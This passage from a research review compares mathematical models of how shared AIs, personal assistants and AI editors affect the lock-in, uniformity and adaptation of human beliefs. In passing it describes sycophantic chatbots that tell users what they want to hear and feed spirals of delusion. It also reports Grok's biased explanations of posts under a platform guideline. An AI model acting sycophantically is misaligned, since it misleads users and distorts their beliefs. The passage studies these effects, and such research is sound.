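Ye and colleagues advise testing several families of language models before making any claim about language-model agents in general. They also separate changes that should affect the result, such as who is connected to whom, from changes that should not, such as bullet points in the prompt. If a result depends on the first kind, the researcher should state the conditions under which it holds. A result that depends on the second kind is what Galán and colleagues would call an artefact. A modeller could also treat the language model and the prompt format as inputs and calculate sensitivity indices for both.

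The design also has to separate influence between agents from the language model's own biases. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way to do this, in which two agents discuss twelve topics from a range of starting opinions. Each topic has a positive and a negative wording, such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat". If agents drift towards agreeing with both, they are responding to the statement's form rather than its content.

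The most useful control for Qiu and colleagues' simulation would be an authority that cannot read the agents' beliefs. If the group still ended near 0.9 on Ginsburg, the feedback loop would not be the cause. Researchers could also give the agents fresh evidence and vary their trust to test for the threshold in Qiu and colleagues' equations. Finding it would be much better support than convergence alone.

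None of this would show that people behave in the same way. That would require testing human groups with the same task, starting opinions and instructions. Gaubert and colleagues' design comes close, but a network of 200 people provides only one observation of a network's final state. Matching their 21 Grok runs would take 4,200 participants.

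## Which conclusions about AI and human values hold across models?

Simulations with language-model agents do not yet provide an independent check on predictions about AI and human values, but the equation models can check one another. The methods described so far combine into a six-step procedure:

1. State the claim as a conditional: if this mechanism is present, then this result follows.
2. List the auxiliary assumptions, including any that the program has no input for, such as an event that can never happen.
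3. Vary the parameters, then the updating rule, then the kind of model.
4. Try to break the result, starting with the assumptions most likely to be producing it.
5. Record the conditions under which the result holds.
6. Test those conditions against data.

This section applies the procedure to four claims, using models of a shared AI (Qiu and colleagues), personal assistants (Tomašev and colleagues) and an AI editor (Tsirtsis and colleagues). *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth model with individual agents. Each person measures an unknown number once, with some error, and gets no further evidence. People then repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs with the output of an AI, which is a running average of everyone's beliefs. They always end up agreeing. The "learning gap" is the distance between the number they agree on and the plain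 average of their measurements.

### Does stronger AI influence slow adaptation?

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, if an AI draws people towards views they held earlier, they adapt more slowly when conditions change. This holds for all positive parameter values, and the network does not affect the average if social ties are mutual and everyone faces the same environment. However, the result depends on the updating rule. The comparison of three rules showed that an outdated assistant has no effect on people who ignore it and helps people keep up if they move away from it.

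Changing the kind of model is harder, because the truth in Qiu and colleagues' model never changes. But their equations do determine how old the information behind people's beliefs is. Write G for the product (N−1)λ₁λ₂, the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks on a trip from the users to the AI and back. Each trip takes two rounds. If G is below 1 and we leave out the AI's own measurements, the users' average belief after many rounds is

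(1 − G) × [private estimate now + G × (two rounds ago) + G² × (four rounds ago) + …]

The average age of these estimates is 2G/(1 − G) rounds, which is 2 rounds if G is 0.5 and 18 if G is 0.9. Trusting the AI more raises G and makes people rely on older estimates, so the claim holds in this model too. But these users also always move towards the AI, so the agreement doesn't address the objection about repulsion.

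Tsirtsis and colleagues' model has no outside environment. Taken literally, AI speeds things up in it, because average opinion closes a fraction 1 − m(1 − g) of its remaining distance each round, and stronger editing (a smaller m) raises that fraction. But suppose that an event shifts everybody's first opinion by 0.1. Without AI, the average would eventually shift by 0.1 as well. With editing, and with equal attachment and balanced influence, it shifts by only

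0.1 × g / [1 − m(1 − g)]

With g = 0.1 and m = 0.9, that is about 0.053. People settle sooner, but they only ever make about half of the adjustment.

Tsirtsis and colleagues mention a model by Chao Li and others that extends the Hegselmann-Krause model to AI, but its AI systems have fixed opinions and so cannot repeat people's earlier views back to them. Some evidence favours assimilation even when opinions are far apart. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments by Thomas Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. But that AI argued against the participants' views, and people may respond differently to an assistant that repeats their earlier views.

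### Does an AI that learns more from people reduce lock-in?

Tomašev and colleagues find that an assistant that learns faster holds people back less. In Qiu and colleagues' model, an AI that learns more heavily from its users can push them past the threshold into permanent error. "Learning more" means different things in the two models, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

In the assistant model, λ sets how quickly new information about the user replaces old information, and the assistant's picture of the user is always an average of the user's past values. In the shared-AI model, λ₁ is instead a weight that sets how much confidence the AI takes from each user, and a more confident AI has more influence on everybody. This AI replaces its picture of the users' beliefs in every round, so it already learns at full speed.

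Giving it a speed as well separates the two effects. Suppose that the AI replaces only a fraction s of the confidence it has taken from users in each round, and keeps the rest. The threshold stays at G = 1, because s changes when confidence arrives and not how much of it arrives. The speed matters on both sides of the threshold, but in opposite ways:

| Learning speed s | Average age of estimates if G = 0.5 | Time for the echo to double if G = 1.1 |
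|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 rounds | 15 rounds |
| 0.1 | 11 rounds | 77 rounds |

Faster learning keeps beliefs up to date below the threshold, as it does in the assistant model, but above the threshold it makes the group lock in sooner, from fewer measurements.

The two papers also define lock-in differently. Tomašev and colleagues define it as a long failure to keep up with the environment, and their equations do not represent confidence. Qiu and colleagues define it as permanent confidence in a false estimate, so a population that was only slow to keep up would not count as locked in. An AI can therefore reduce one kind of lock-in while causing the other.

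In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI's weights always add up to 1, but fast updating is still a problem. If the AI updates too quickly, no range of training weights improves learning across all the networks and patterns of AI use they consider. If it updates slowly enough, such a range exists. They attribute this to a fast AI tracking current beliefs, which people's networks and the AI itself have already distorted.

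A small example shows the advantage of an AI that updates slowly. Three people, including Ana, each give 60 per cent of their social weight to Ana and 20 per cent to each of the other two. Without AI, Ana's measurement makes up 60 per cent of the final consensus, when a fair share would be 33 per cent. An AI is then added that weights all three people equally, and everyone gives it a weight of 0.2. If the AI replaces 90 per cent of its output each round, Ana's share falls to 55 per cent. If it replaces only 10 per cent, her share falls to 42 per cent, because the AI keeps repeating the fair average it formed at the start.

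Old information is useful when the truth is fixed and the best evidence came first, but harmful when the world keeps changing. The comparison therefore supports no general claim about learning speed. Tsirtsis and colleagues' model cannot help settle the question because its AI editor never learns.

### Does AI make values more uniform?

This claim depends on whether people share the same AI. In Tomašev and colleagues' basic model, a personal assistant's pull disappears once the environment stops changing, so it doesn't affect where people end up and can't be the source of any lasting uniformity.

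Social influence is one reason people's values settle away from their best values. Suppose two groups have best values of +1 and −1. If social influence and learning from the environment have their equal default strengths, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33, with or without assistants. How much groups blend depends on the network. In a simulation with ten groups, people with random ties merged into one cluster, but people who regularly switched their ties to the ten others most like themselves stayed in distinct clusters.

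Even without social ties, the groups move closer together when their assistants also follow the same developer's fixed values, as described earlier, or learn from one another. For example, if each of two assistants learns from the other as strongly as from its own user, users with best values of +1 and −1 settle at about +0.43 and −0.43 without ever meeting.

While conditions are changing, personal assistants slow both divergence and convergence between two groups. They keep the groups similar for longer if the groups' best values are drifting apart, and preserve the old differences if the best values are converging.

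In Qiu and colleagues' model, everyone shares one AI, so above the lock-in threshold they all adopt the same error. Below it they also end up agreeing, but only because there is one truth and each person would find it alone. We can test whether sharing matters by giving each user a separate AI. The threshold for each pair is then λ₁λ₂ = 1, so lock-in requires the user or the AI to trust the other more than itself. Qiu and colleagues say that personalisation only shrinks the echo chamber to one user, and pairs that locked in would indeed still settle on errors. But the errors would differ between pairs, so the population would stay diverse instead of becoming uniform.

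Tsirtsis and colleagues' main result is that the AI shifts the average opinion towards its own leaning. Their equations also imply that it changes the spread of opinions. For example, two camps might start at 0.25 and 0.75, with members who give 90 per cent of their social weight to their own side, and g = 0.3. Without AI the camps end 0.34 apart, and with an AI editor of strength m = 0.9 they end 0.30 apart. If everyone gave equal weight to everyone else, the editor would shift the average without changing the gap. The narrowing also assumes that the editor moves all opinions towards one point. An editor that strengthened statements on both sides could widen the gap.

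Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models from different companies had largely similar opinions and editing biases, so people who use rival assistants may still be influenced in the same direction. A platform can also influence its users in a common direction through a small design choice. When the team tested the instructions that the social network X gives its AI, Grok, for explaining posts, Grok supported the stance of anti-abortion posts more often than that of pro-choice posts. Without a guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the bias was no longer statistically significant.

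### Does lock-in have a sharp threshold?

As shown earlier, Qiu and colleagues' threshold stops depending on the number of users if the AI divides a fixed total of trust among them. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, that total is 1 and λ₁ = 1/(N−1). Then

G = (N−1) × 1/(N−1) × λ₂ = λ₂

If users trust the AI no more than they trust themselves, λ₂ is at most 1, and the group never passes the threshold. The same is true when trust is fixed but unequal. G is then the sum over users of the AI's trust in each user times that user's trust in the AI, and it cannot exceed 1 if the AI's weights add up to 1 and no user's trust exceeds 1.

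Averaging, which Acemoglu and colleagues use, is a reasonable alternative, but it can understate how reliable a combined estimate is. If 100 people each make one independent measurement with a variance of 1, the average of all 100 has a variance of 0.01. An AI that only averages confidence would present this estimate as no more reliable than one person's. A user who gave it the same weight as their own measurement would end up with a variance of about 0.26. Adding confidence is right when users' beliefs are independent, and averaging is right when they all repeat the same information. Real users are probably somewhere in between, and their beliefs become less independent as they consult the same AI.

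Tomašev and colleagues' model has no threshold, since people always recover from a single shock. But recovery becomes very slow when λ is so small that the assistant hardly learns. With the other parameters at their defaults, the slowest part of the gap takes about 32 steps to halve when λ is 0.1, 220 when it is 0.01, and 2,100 when it is 0.001. These times grow smoothly as λ falls, but in a run of 150 steps, populations with either of the two smaller values would look as if they would never recover.

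This stability is easy to break. Suppose that the assistant exaggerates, so that a user at 0.2 hears a view of 0.2k, with k above 1. The system is then stable only if

k < 1 + w/α

which is 1.5 with the default parameters and 1.1 if α is 0.5. Above this limit the assistant's pull outweighs what people learn from the environment, and their values run off towards an extreme. The learning speed λ does not affect the limit, just as s did not affect the threshold in the shared-AI model.

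An exaggerating assistant resembles a sycophantic chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) models users who talk both to such chatbots and to one another. It describes earlier work in which feedback beyond a critical strength produced persistent delusions, and a model by Gallacher in which a chatbot becomes more sycophantic as its user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral into delusion. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, sycophancy only hides the gap between user and assistant, so it creates no threshold.

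The shared-AI model and the exaggerating-assistant variant both have a sharp threshold where feedback through the AI starts to outweigh independent evidence. Tsirtsis and colleagues' linear version has no such threshold, because the editor and people's attachment to their first opinions both weaken each round of influence. It has one equilibrium, and the AI's effect grows smoothly. Wu and colleagues claim a critical level of reliance on AI, but their printed equations do not produce one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there is a threshold in the speed of updating, but it separates cases in which a designer can find reliable training weights from cases in which none exist. Beliefs do not change suddenly when the AI crosses it.

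| Claim | Verdict | What decides it | Tsirtsis and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI influence slows adaptation | Holds under assimilation, can reverse under repulsion | Whether people move towards an AI that is out of date | People settle faster but adjust less |
| An AI that learns more from people reduces lock-in | No general answer | Speed or weight of learning, and whether the truth changes | Cannot test it, since the AI never learns |
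| AI makes values more uniform | Holds for a shared AI or shared values, not for separate personal assistants | Whether the same pull acts on everyone | Shifts the average and can narrow the spread |
| Lock-in has a sharp threshold | Holds in some models only | Whether feedback can outweigh new evidence | No threshold in the straight-line version |

### A core that the models share

None of the four claims holds without conditions, but the models of Qiu and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues suggest a narrower claim that if an AI presents people's own past views back to them as new evidence, they correct those views more slowly or less completely when better evidence arrives.

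Suppose somebody's values have moved from 0.2 to 0.3 in an environment where 0.8 would suit them best. With w = 0.05, experience moves them forward by 0.025 in the next step. If α is 0.1, an assistant that still places them at 0.2 pulls them back by 0.01, so they make only 60 per cent of the correction they would have made from experience alone. Correction also slows in the shared-AI model, because the view the AI returns makes people surer of what they already believed, and each new measurement then counts for less.

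Removing the mechanism restores the correction in both models. Without an assistant, the default tracking lag halves, and users who ignore the shared AI all find the truth. That is better evidence than the agreement alone, since both teams built the mechanism into their models. The proposed core needs four conditions, and each can fail:

- **The AI's answers depend on what people already think.** Tsirtsis and colleagues' editor has a fixed leaning of its own and does not learn from anyone, yet it also weakens correction. Finding that people adjust too little would therefore not show that an AI was returning their own views.
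- **People move towards the AI's answer.** If an outdated answer repels them, the effect reverses.
- **People do not discount the answer for where it came from.** Discounting their own part in it is not enough. If each of 100 users subtracted their own earlier belief from what the shared AI told them, G would fall only from 100λ₁λ₂ to 99λ₁λ₂. The rest of the echo returns through other users, who have also listened to the AI. With a personal assistant, the same subtraction would remove the echo completely.
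- **Better evidence keeps arriving from outside the loop.** In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, all the evidence arrives at the start, and an AI that repeats old views can improve the consensus.

As with the tracking lag, weaker correction is not always harmful, since the earlier views may be the better ones.

Two models are also a small sample, and both use assimilative influence. They differ in whether people share one AI or have personal assistants, whether the target is a fixed truth or moves, and whether confidence is represented. The result therefore does not depend on any of those choices, but it could still depend on an assumption both teams made, such as that people respond in proportion to their distance from the AI.

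### How much of this has anyone measured?

Researchers have measured parts of the loop separately. Costello's experiments show that an AI can change beliefs, and Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how language models alter what people write. They also found that a model's stated opinions correlate only moderately (0.41) with its editing bias. On atheism, the stated opinions and the editing bias were in opposite directions, so surveying chatbots' opinions would not be enough to predict which way they push people.

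There is much less evidence on the complete loop, in which AI makes people's output more alike and that output then trains the next AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this loop as unstudied. The WildChat study looked for signs of it in real conversations, with mixed results. Social influence models without AI have not forecast opinion surveys better than assuming no change, so a good fit to past data would not strongly support any of these models.

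The loop may also become harder to study. Developers can keep AI-written text out of their training data by filtering it or by paying people to write new material. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that this does not make people independent of AI again, because the writers may already have formed their views with its help. In the shared-AI model, breaking the loop completely would require the AI to learn only from what people knew before they consulted it.
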